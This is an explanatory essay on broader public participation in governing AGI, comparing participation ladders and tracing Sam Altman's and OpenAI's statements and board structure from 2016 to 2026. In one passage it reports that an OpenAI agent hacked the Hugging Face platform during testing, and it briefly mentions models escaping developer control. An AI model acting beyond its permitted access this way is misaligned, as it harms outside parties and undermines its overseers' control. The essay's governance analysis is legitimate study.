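# Broader participation in governing AGI, and Sam Altman's support for it

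## Which decisions are at stake, and what it means to take part in them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and companies define it more loosely. In February 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in most domains.

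Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable current models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments define them in different ways. New York's AI safety law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Australian government, which plans its own binding rules, uses capability instead, referring to the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge.

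Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the company's 2023 post that it wanted the governance of AGI to be "widely and fairly shared". It is hard to agree or disagree with that goal without knowing which decisions other people would get to make. A decision right is the recognised power to make or block a given decision, so that others must comply. For example, a company's charter and bylaws set out what its board's finance committee may decide, and the law limits how it may do so. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "unilateral authority" for the power to decide within some field without anyone else's approval. A frontier developer comes close to having this authority on most questions about AGI today.

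### Six decisions

Governing AGI involves at least six decisions: whether to train a more capable system, whether to release it, how it should behave by default, who gets access, how to divide the gains, and when to stop. Different people could hold the right to make each one. In 2023, OpenAI listed governance, the sharing of benefits and the sharing of access as separate questions for a global conversation. It also asked for public standards on when a developer should halt a training run, release a model or withdraw one.

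The developer decides whether to train a model. At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. An internal advisory group may review the findings, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, has oversight, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

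The same company then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wanted more time to meet its own safety standards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company judged that the earlier Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability on a scale the company had written, and it also set the safeguards for release.

Outside control needs to cover training as well as release, because a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An outside body with power only over releases would have been too late to prevent the hack.

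The developer also writes the rules for how a model behaves by default, including what it refuses, how frank it is, and whose wishes it puts first. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. People who help write the rules would therefore have somewhat less influence over how models behave than over what the rules say.

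The developer also controls access. It sets the price, picks the customers and decides whether to publish the model's weights (the trained numbers that let anyone with the hardware run and change it). It can lose this control if the weights leak. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case, and someone leaked them onto a public file-sharing network within about a week.

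The gains go first to the companies' owners and to customers who profit from using the models, and legislatures can tax those gains. This is the only one of the six decisions where governments already hold a strong and familiar power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the value.

For now, developers mostly decide when to stop. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and later cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Tam (2026), in *United States*, reports that members of the US Congress have proposed ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but that none of those bills had become law by November 2026. AEI's *Regulating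 the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws passed in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Stopping is listed separately from training because evidence of danger may appear only partway through, so whoever approved the start needs some way to withdraw that approval.

The developers hold these rights not because anyone assigned them, but because they own the models and control the computers, and the law has so far done little to limit those rights.

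### How much of a say

The usual scale for measuring participation in a decision comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on her work as an adviser to Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. She ranked what officials called "participation" on eight rungs, according to how much power residents had over the result. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials put residents on committees to engineer their support or tried to cure them of their supposed failings. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. She counted only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, as power.

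Most proposals for participation in governing AGI fall into four levels: being informed, being consulted, deciding jointly, and holding a veto or the final say. Arnstein gives an example of each, and these examples are more useful than the labels.

In Providence, Rhode Island, a city official told a residents' meeting where six small playgrounds would go. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but four of the playgrounds were for the white district. When black representatives objected, he gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot that most residents did not follow, and the meeting endorsed the plan. The official was informing the residents, and a developer that publishes a safety framework is also informing, however good the framework is.

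In consultation, officials ask for people's views but remain free to ignore them. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials held a large, hostile meeting on a grant proposal that residents had had no part in drafting, and asked for a show of hands on questions such as whether people favoured a health clinic. Consultation does sometimes change a decision. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same storekeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But according to Arnstein, consultation gives people no assurance that their views will affect the decision. A few seats on a board where others hold the majority are hardly better, and she classed them as placation.

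Decision-making becomes joint when neither side can change the ground rules alone. Residents in Philadelphia forced the city to rewrite its application for federal money. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences over it. In New Haven, residents won a majority on the board that reviewed the plan, with eleven of its twenty-one seats. Even there, federal law left the city council with a final veto. Decision rights are layered in companies too, so a public panel could have the last word on a chatbot's rules while the board above it could still close the product.

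About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced the negotiation. Arnstein concluded that people with power normally give it up only under pressure. If that holds for AI, a chief executive who offers to share power would be rare, and the terms of the offer would deserve close scrutiny. It may not hold, because her evidence comes from one country and a few federal programmes, and she meant the ladder to provoke. She also conceded that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs.

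Arnstein's ladder is also harder to apply to AGI than to a neighbourhood. Everyone in Philadelphia knew roughly who the residents were. AGI could affect the whole world, so somebody first has to choose whose participation counts, and somebody has to phrase the question. Ovadya and colleagues address this more directly than Arnstein does. They treat the population and the question as inputs that every democratic process needs, and they grade the transfer of power from a company or government in six levels, based partly on who can start the process.

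| Level | What the public process does | What the company keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Every decision |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company asks | The choice of question, and freedom to interpret the answer as it likes |
| 2 | Writes complete rules, which take effect by default | A power to amend or veto them, by a procedure or criteria it set beforehand |
| 3 | Writes rules that the company must carry out if they are feasible | The choice of when to hold a process, and on what |
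| 4 | Starts automatically when a certain condition arises, with binding results | The design of the process |
| 5 | Also settles when and how such processes run | Nothing within that field |

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is easy to overlook. A company could promise to obey a citizens' panel but never convene one on anything important. A company can also be at different levels for different decisions, for example Level 2 for releasing models and Level 4 for the rules of their behaviour, so it makes little sense to call a whole company democratic or undemocratic.

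Most existing practice ranks low on either scale. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports on a study that applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research on participation in AI and found that most of it informs or consults. It also describes an investigation, based on published research and interviews with practitioners, which found that most efforts come after developers have made the core design decisions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many initiatives, such as user surveys and one-off consultations, in the tokenistic middle of the ladder. These findings concern AI projects in general, so they are only a rough guide to frontier developers. The late timing probably matters as much as the low level of participation, because people who join after the design is fixed can still affect how a system behaves but have little say in whether it should be built at all.

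A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that making participants' result binding can lock in a bad decision if the participants are ill-informed or unrepresentative. Arnstein also found unrepresentative participation in most Model Cities, where the residents who took part spoke more for the upwardly mobile working class than for the unemployed or the young.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

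AI companies often say that they are democratising AI, and Seger and colleagues found them using the phrase for four different things.

Democratising *use* means making AI tools easier and cheaper for many people to use. Microsoft and Stability AI, which makes an image generator, have both described democratisation this way. Democratising *development* means letting more people help to build AI, as when over a thousand volunteers around the world built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* means sharing them more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would bind themselves to give away part of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded a large share of the world's economic output, such as 1%. Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about AI, including who may use, build and share it, and on what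 terms.

Broader use of AGI concerns the decision about access, and broader sharing of profits concerns the decision about dividing the gains. Broader participation in development also mostly concerns access, in this case to weights and computing power. Broader participation in governance can extend to all six decisions.

AI can become more democratic in one sense without becoming more democratic in another. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from running it, and someone could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. Suppose a representative panel of citizens, with binding power, hears the evidence and votes to license the tool to a handful of laboratories, on condition that the medicines reach anyone who needs them. Governance would become more democratic and use less so, while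 the benefits might spread as widely as if everyone had the tool. If the company instead chose to put the tool online for free, use would become as democratic as it can be, but nobody outside the company would have taken part in the decision.

Seger and colleagues infer that governance takes precedence over the other three, because wide access is only worth having if the people it affects would want it. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in its 2023 post that democratised access leads to decentralised power, among other things. This is partly right, since people with capable tools can compete with large organisations, check their claims and organise against them. But access does not give people a right to decide. A subscriber to a very capable model still cannot block the training of the next one, and the company that sold the subscription can usually end it.

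### Three questions for any proposal

Proposals to share the governance of AGI range from user surveys to world bodies, and three questions make them comparable:

1. Who decides?
2. Which of the six decisions do they get?
3. Does the result bind the company or government that has to carry it out?

How many people take part, which decisions they take part in and whether the result is binding can vary independently. A company that polls ten million users about its chatbot's manner involves a great many people in one decision, but has no obligation to do what they prefer. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), is close to the reverse. Under it, the US Department of Commerce could block a model's release or use only by asking a federal judge to halt it, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion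 in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The judge's order would bind the company, but only one department and one judge would have a say. The bill would cover release and stopping in extreme cases, and would not change how the other four decisions are made.

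## What Sam Altman has said about sharing the governance of AGI

Altman has talked about sharing control of AGI since 2016, in interviews, on his blog and social media accounts, and in published OpenAI documents. His interview remarks are only loose personal commitments. Texts on OpenAI's website are company positions that employees, journalists and regulators can quote back at the company, though they are not contracts. Altman has often been more specific about the public's role in interviews than in OpenAI's documents, which go into more detail about inspectors and auditors.

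### An elected board

In 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old and had nothing to sell, Altman told the *New Yorker* that the organization was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He added that if he were not part of the project, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, later reprinted the quotation in *Sam Altman, then and now*.

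Altman proposed an elected board and said who would vote for it, and he has not been as specific about voters since. But OpenAI was still planning the method at the time, and he did not describe how the election would work, especially in countries that do not hold free elections for their own governments. He also did not say which decisions the board would make, or whether OpenAI would have to obey it.

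Altman's reason for the plan was that people should have a say in what happens to them, even if OpenAI's researchers are wise and well-meaning. He was not claiming that voters would make better decisions than the researchers. His reason applies to everybody on Earth, which is a large part of why the plan is so hard to carry out.

### 2023: the goal without a mechanism

OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* set the goal of "widely and fairly shared" governance. It also called for "public consultation for major decisions" and for great scrutiny of everyone trying to build AGI. Consultation would not bind the company, and OpenAI did not say which decisions counted as major.

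OpenAI went a little further on how AI may be used. It wanted society to agree on extremely wide bounds, within which individual users would have a lot of discretion. It hoped that "the institutions of the world" would eventually settle those bounds, and planned experiments to gather outside views in the meantime. It also wanted independent auditors to examine new systems before release, and major governments to have some insight into training runs above a certain size. Auditors can embarrass a developer, and informed governments can legislate, but neither measure by itself lets the public decide.

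Altman described a different approach in a 2023 interview with Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News, a few months after ChatGPT came out. She asked who should be responsible for the chatbot's guardrails, and he replied, "Society should." When she asked how, he said one possibility was for representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions to come together and write a governing document on what the system should and should not do, according to The New Atlantis.

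Having governments negotiate a document is much easier to arrange than a world election, since they do it all the time. But it would give citizens of democracies only an indirect say, through the government that sends a negotiator, and citizens of dictatorships no say at all.

OpenAI's most ambitious wording appears in *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), which Altman signed with two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". Bounds are the limits on what any system may do, and defaults are how a system behaves when the user has not changed its settings. Letting people decide these went further than the February post, which had asked for consultation. The three men admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism", but they planned to experiment,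 and OpenAI's later projects to collect public input grew out of that plan.

The founders had a much clearer idea of how to control the developers. They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would cover any project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict their deployment. Companies could start by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law. The authority would have binding powers, but the founders did not say who would appoint its leaders or whether the public would help choose them. The public also had no institution for deciding on bounds and defaults, as the founders wanted it to do.

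The two proposals also seem to conflict. The founders wanted the agency to stick to existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries. But they also wanted the whole world to decide the bounds and defaults, which surely include what an AI may say. The world could perhaps set a few outer limits and let each country fill in the rest, but the founders did not spell this out.

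They did not propose letting the public decide whether to build superintelligence at all. They argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost was falling every year and more and more groups were trying, so stopping everyone would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. If they were right, a public vote against superintelligence would have been very hard to enforce. But the public might still want to make that judgement for itself, and the people who made it were running one of the companies that a ban would have stopped.

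At the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco in June 2023, Altman said that no one person, including himself, should be trusted with this technology. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman: You should not trust Sam Altman* reports that he wanted control of the largest models to be shared democratically among all people in the near future, but expresses doubt that this will happen.

For the time being, he pointed to an existing safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg that month. Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, describe how he presented OpenAI's unusual structure, with a nonprofit board above a profit-making company, as a firebreak against reckless development. The board's power to fire him was real and binding, although it had only a handful of members and outsiders had not elected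 them.

The board did fire him in November 2023, but he was back as chief executive within days. The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about existential risk, told Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Whether or not the board was right to dismiss him, it had the legal right to do so and still could not keep him out. An elected world board would face the same difficulty unless it had some power over the company's staff and investors.

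### Three senses of "democratic"

Altman and OpenAI have used "democratic" and "democratise" in at least three senses, so it is easy to mistake these statements for a single long-running commitment to democracy. Progress in one sense can happen without progress in the others.

The 2016 board and the May 2023 post both involve people around the world deciding something about AI by voting or deliberating.

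The word also means *wide access to the product*. According to The Decoder, Altman wrote on his blog in February 2025 that many people at OpenAI expected to give the public more control over the technology than before, including by open-sourcing more of it. This is control over one's own copy of a model. In the same post he predicted that there would probably be "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular". He evidently expected somebody other than the general public to make those decisions, though this does not contradict democracy outright, since elected governments make unpopular decisions too. A year later, in remarks that Business Today (2026) summarised, he again argued for broad access, calling democratisation the safest path and warning against a single company or country holding the most advanced AI.

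The third sense is *leadership by democratic countries*. In July 2024, Altman published an op-ed in the *Washington Post* that presented the future as a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. He warned that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, could force companies to share user data and could use AI to develop cyberweapons. Fortune (2024) lists the four things he wanted a coalition led by the United States to do:

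1. adopt robust security measures, so that the coalition keeps its lead;
2. build much more infrastructure, from data centres to power plants;
3. agree on a "commercial diplomacy policy", with rules on AI exports and foreign investment;
4. find new models for setting worldwide norms on developing and deploying AI.

Altman pointed to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, as an example for setting the norms. Setting norms is the only item on the list that would clearly limit what American developers may do, and most of the other items would help them stay ahead. Altman granted that finding "the right decision-making body is important", but said the bottom line was that democratic AI had the lead. In this usage, a model can count as democratic AI because its developer is based in a democratic country, even if that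 company makes every decision about it alone.

This sense has a reasonable defence. Nobody can hold an honest vote in a dictatorship, and a coalition of elected governments may be the closest thing to popular control over AI that is achievable soon. If an authoritarian state reached superintelligence first, its own citizens and everyone else might lose whatever say they had. But the defence only works if the elected governments use their power over the companies. This sense also leaves out people who live under authoritarian rule, whom the phrase "people around the world" had included a year earlier.

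In a November 2024 interview with Debora Spar of Harvard Business School, Altman said that in a functioning society AGI would be a government project, according to Lider's *Sam Altman*, a Croatian report on the conversation. Since it was not, he thought it better for AGI to go ahead as an American project. This position differs considerably from the 2016 plan, though it does treat private control as second best.

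He then suggested a new form of participation. An AI could talk to each person for several hours about their values, then tell everyone that it could not satisfy them all but could work towards a consensus. The result would shape how the system behaves. The difficulty is deciding how to weigh people's views. A model would combine billions of conversations into one answer, and the company that trained it would have a great deal of influence over how it did so. People who doubted the answer could not check it by recounting, as they can with votes. He did not say who would check the result, or what would happen if people rejected it.

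Altman returned to the idea of democratic control in early March 2026, under more pressure this time because of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had wanted guarantees that the US military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Department of War blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal within hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that Altman defended the deal in a question-and-answer session on X while admitting that the "optics don't look good". In another post, which appears in Techmeme's *Sam Altman says "the democratic process must stay in control"*, he wrote that we must also "democratize AI" and that no private company should decide the fate of the world.

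In this dispute, the democratic process meant the elected US government, rather than a company that wanted to limit what the government could do. Altman had a point, because a company that sets conditions on its country's defence policy is also exercising power that nobody voted to give it. But an elected government is not the same as its defence department, people outside the United States had no vote in the matter, and Altman's position suited the company that got the contract.

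### From April to December 2026

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote a personal blog post, quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. He compared AGI to the ring of power in Tolkien's novels, which people want to control once they have seen it. His solution was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". He proposed to do this by empowering individuals and making sure that the democratic system stays in control.

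This is clearer than most of his statements because he lists access and democratic control separately and says both are needed. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power, and would work within the democratic process even when it was messy and slow. "Stakeholder" understates the role of a company that decides whether to train its models, when to release them and how they behave. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* was sceptical for another reason, asking who had made the AI debate so heated in the first place. Its columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

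Later that month, Altman put the same idea into company policy in *Our principles*, dated 26 April. Only Altman signed it, but OpenAI published it as the set of principles that guide its work. Under the first principle, "Democratization", he wrote that besides giving everyone access, OpenAI needed to ensure that key decisions about AI were made through "democratic processes and with egalitarian principles, and not just" by AI labs. The phrase "not just" allows almost any division of power, including one in which the labs consult the public but make the decisions themselves. Altman did not say which decisions are key, or what would count as a democratic process.

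On 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, and "not only" the companies building the most capable systems. They also wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation that coordinates the leading AI projects, and that one of its goals should be to make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when safety or society needs time to catch up. Of the six decisions, slowing development is closest to the one about when to stop. They did not say who would belong to the organisation, or whether it could overrule a company that disagreed. Altman returned to the idea of an international forum in an op-ed in July.

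The same document shows how much OpenAI still expected to decide for itself. The company's stated goals were to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. The document said that AI systems were expected to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and that AI doing AI research would soon determine the pace of progress. If that is right, whether to automate that research is one of the most important decisions anyone will make about AGI. The document said that automating it would help people "collectively decide the path toward the future", but it presented automation as a company goal and did not suggest that anyone outside the company should approve it first.

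Altman's other statements that summer and autumn were broader. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra, published on 23 August, he said the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future", but he proposed no procedure for achieving this. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026) takes him to mean that social choices, rather than a few companies, should steer AI. According to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, listeners believed he was referring to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If so, the remark was partly an attack on a competitor.

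According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman wrote on 14 September that AI progress could go very badly in two ways: humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in one person or company. He repeated both warnings when he briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, extending the second to a small number of companies or countries. He also said, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, that developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. Someone would have to judge whether that case was strong enough, but The Tribune's short account does not mention who.

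The two dangers call for different remedies, and from then on Altman talked more about the first. In a post reported on 4 November, he wrote that people should not "cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. "People" here means humans as opposed to machines, so the requirement would be met even if ten executives controlled every advanced AI.

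He and Brockman developed the argument in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people that would loosen as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. They wrote that how far it should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". Altman wrote on X that day that society would have to decide this soon (reprinted in NDTV Profit, 2026). He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and admitted that it was not a natural position for him.

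This is a real change from 2023, when Altman and his co-founders proposed that the public decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but treated the building of superintelligence as more or less inevitable. In the new essay, society would have a say in how capable the systems should be, which directly affects what developers may train. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

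OpenAI had already gone some way towards framing the answer, and "society" is not a body that can give one. OpenAI favoured measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. It also thought the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model. Whoever chooses the measure and the thresholds has already decided much of the question. The essay gives AI developers the job of setting common standards, but it does not explain how society's answer would reach them.

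The next day, Altman spoke at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he predicted progress would keep accelerating through 2027, and that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The report includes nothing from him on limits or shared governance. One news report of a customer event is weak evidence that he had changed his mind overnight, and the November essay appears to be his latest statement on who should decide.

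### Who would decide, and would it bind?

The main statements give the following answers to the questions of who decides, what they decide and whether the result binds.

| Statement | Whose words | Who would decide | What they would decide | Would it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New Yorker*, 2016 | Altman | An elected world board | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, February 2023 | OpenAI | "The institutions of the world", with public consultation | Bounds on use; "major decisions" | Not stated for the bounds; consultation would not |
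| ABC interview, 2023 | Altman | Governments and international institutions | What the system should do | Perhaps, through a "governing document" |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, for OpenAI | People worldwide | Bounds and defaults | No known mechanism |
| The same post | The same | An authority like the IAEA | Safety standards and deployment | Yes |
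| Bloomberg, June 2023 | Altman | OpenAI's board | Who runs OpenAI | In law, but not in the event |
| Op-ed, July 2024 | Altman | A coalition led by the United States | Norms, exports and investment | Yes for export controls; not stated for norms |
| *Our principles*, April 2026 | Altman, for OpenAI | "Democratic processes" | "Key decisions" | Not stated |
| *Built for broad benefit*, June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki, for OpenAI | An international organisation | When to slow down | Not stated |
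| UN Security Council, September 2026 | Altman | Not stated | Whether to train a system | A condition, with no named enforcer |
| *People must remain in control of the future*, November 2026 | Altman, Brockman and OpenAI | "Society" | How far AI may exceed people | Not stated |

Altman and OpenAI have given the public some decisions and have described bodies with binding powers, but they did not say that the public's decisions would bind the company or that the public would choose those bodies' members. The 2016 board might have had both publicly chosen members and binding powers, but Altman never said what powers it would have. The later company documents also tend to refer to "processes" and "society" rather than voters, and it is harder to hold anyone to such terms. Statements of principle are usually vague, though, and OpenAI could not have committed governments to anything.

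### Whether OpenAI dropped the 2016 promise

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced a new safety committee that included Altman. Marcus set the announcement beside the 2016 quotation and asked, "What happened to the wide swaths of the world?" His post also includes a joke that the committee amounted to Altman emailing himself to say that everything was fine.

The comparison is slightly unfair. A company needs its own people responsible for safety even if an elected board sits above them, so the committee is not in itself a broken promise. Altman had also said only that OpenAI was planning a way to hold elections, not that it would hold them. But Marcus could have made his point without the committee. Eight years after the interview, there was no elected board, and Altman was helping to oversee the safety of his own company's work.

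The best reply in OpenAI's own words is its May 2023 admission that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for the world to decide. On this reading, OpenAI kept the aim, found the method much harder than Altman had at first supposed, and ran experiments. *Our principles* partly supports this reading, since it commits the company to democratic processes again ten years later. Altman also wrote there that OpenAI had to be ready to update its positions as it learned, that it would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed, and that it was "very fair to critique us on every decision".

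That reply is not a full answer, and the promise of transparency is its weakest part. The 2023 and 2026 OpenAI documents discussed above do not mention the elected board, let alone explain when or why the company gave it up. Even without knowing how to run a world election, OpenAI could have started with something smaller, such as letting its users elect one director or promising in advance to carry out the public's answer to a single question about ChatGPT's behaviour.

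## How AI companies make these decisions now

Employees and executives make most decisions about OpenAI's models. The board at the top of the organisation chooses its own members, and users do not elect any of OpenAI's directors. Anthropic and Meta have different arrangements, but the wider public has no vote at either company.

### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff first test a new model against the Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version tracks three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development.

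An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and makes a recommendation. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. The group can advise against a release but cannot block it.

Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the framework's thresholds. The memorandum also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The full terms seem to be in a board document from September 2024 that was still not public in November 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several nonprofit advocates.

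The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, so it could in principle stop a release by replacing directors until the board agreed.

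Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure. Altman is one of the nine, so he has a vote on the board that appoints the people who supervise him. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The other two Foundation directors are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. Both attend the Group's board meetings without a vote.

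On the day he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The committee therefore has at least one member who will criticise the company in public, but it may still lack the capacity to do its job. Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own. The Foundation could fix this, because the California memorandum entitles it to whatever staff, research and models it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

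The Foundation also owned 26% of the company when the new structure took effect in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, so it would keep the right to appoint directors even if new investors diluted its stake. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors, but shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

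### The board's power in practice

When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

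The employees had no legal say, but they won because the company was worth little without them and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, though loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation may have mattered more. Under the 2025 structure, the safety committee can order the company to halt a release, but the order would work only if staff and executives carried it out, and a large enough group of them could again threaten to leave.

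### The fight over nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation would have run the business. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no special role in safety, and would have concentrated on charity in areas such as health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", though the attorney general is elected only by voters in Delaware, which has about a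 million inhabitants.

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and other critics published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It is unclear how much the letter contributed. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review six months before the letter appeared, and her office attributes the reversal to prompting by her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. Both could go to court, unlike the signatories, who could supply only arguments and publicity.

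Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
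| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| What is its financial stake? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19%, on reported figures | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |

The third row matters most for AGI. OpenAI previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI at all. It can now object on safety grounds or replace the directors, but it no longer has a separate right to decide what happens to AGI.

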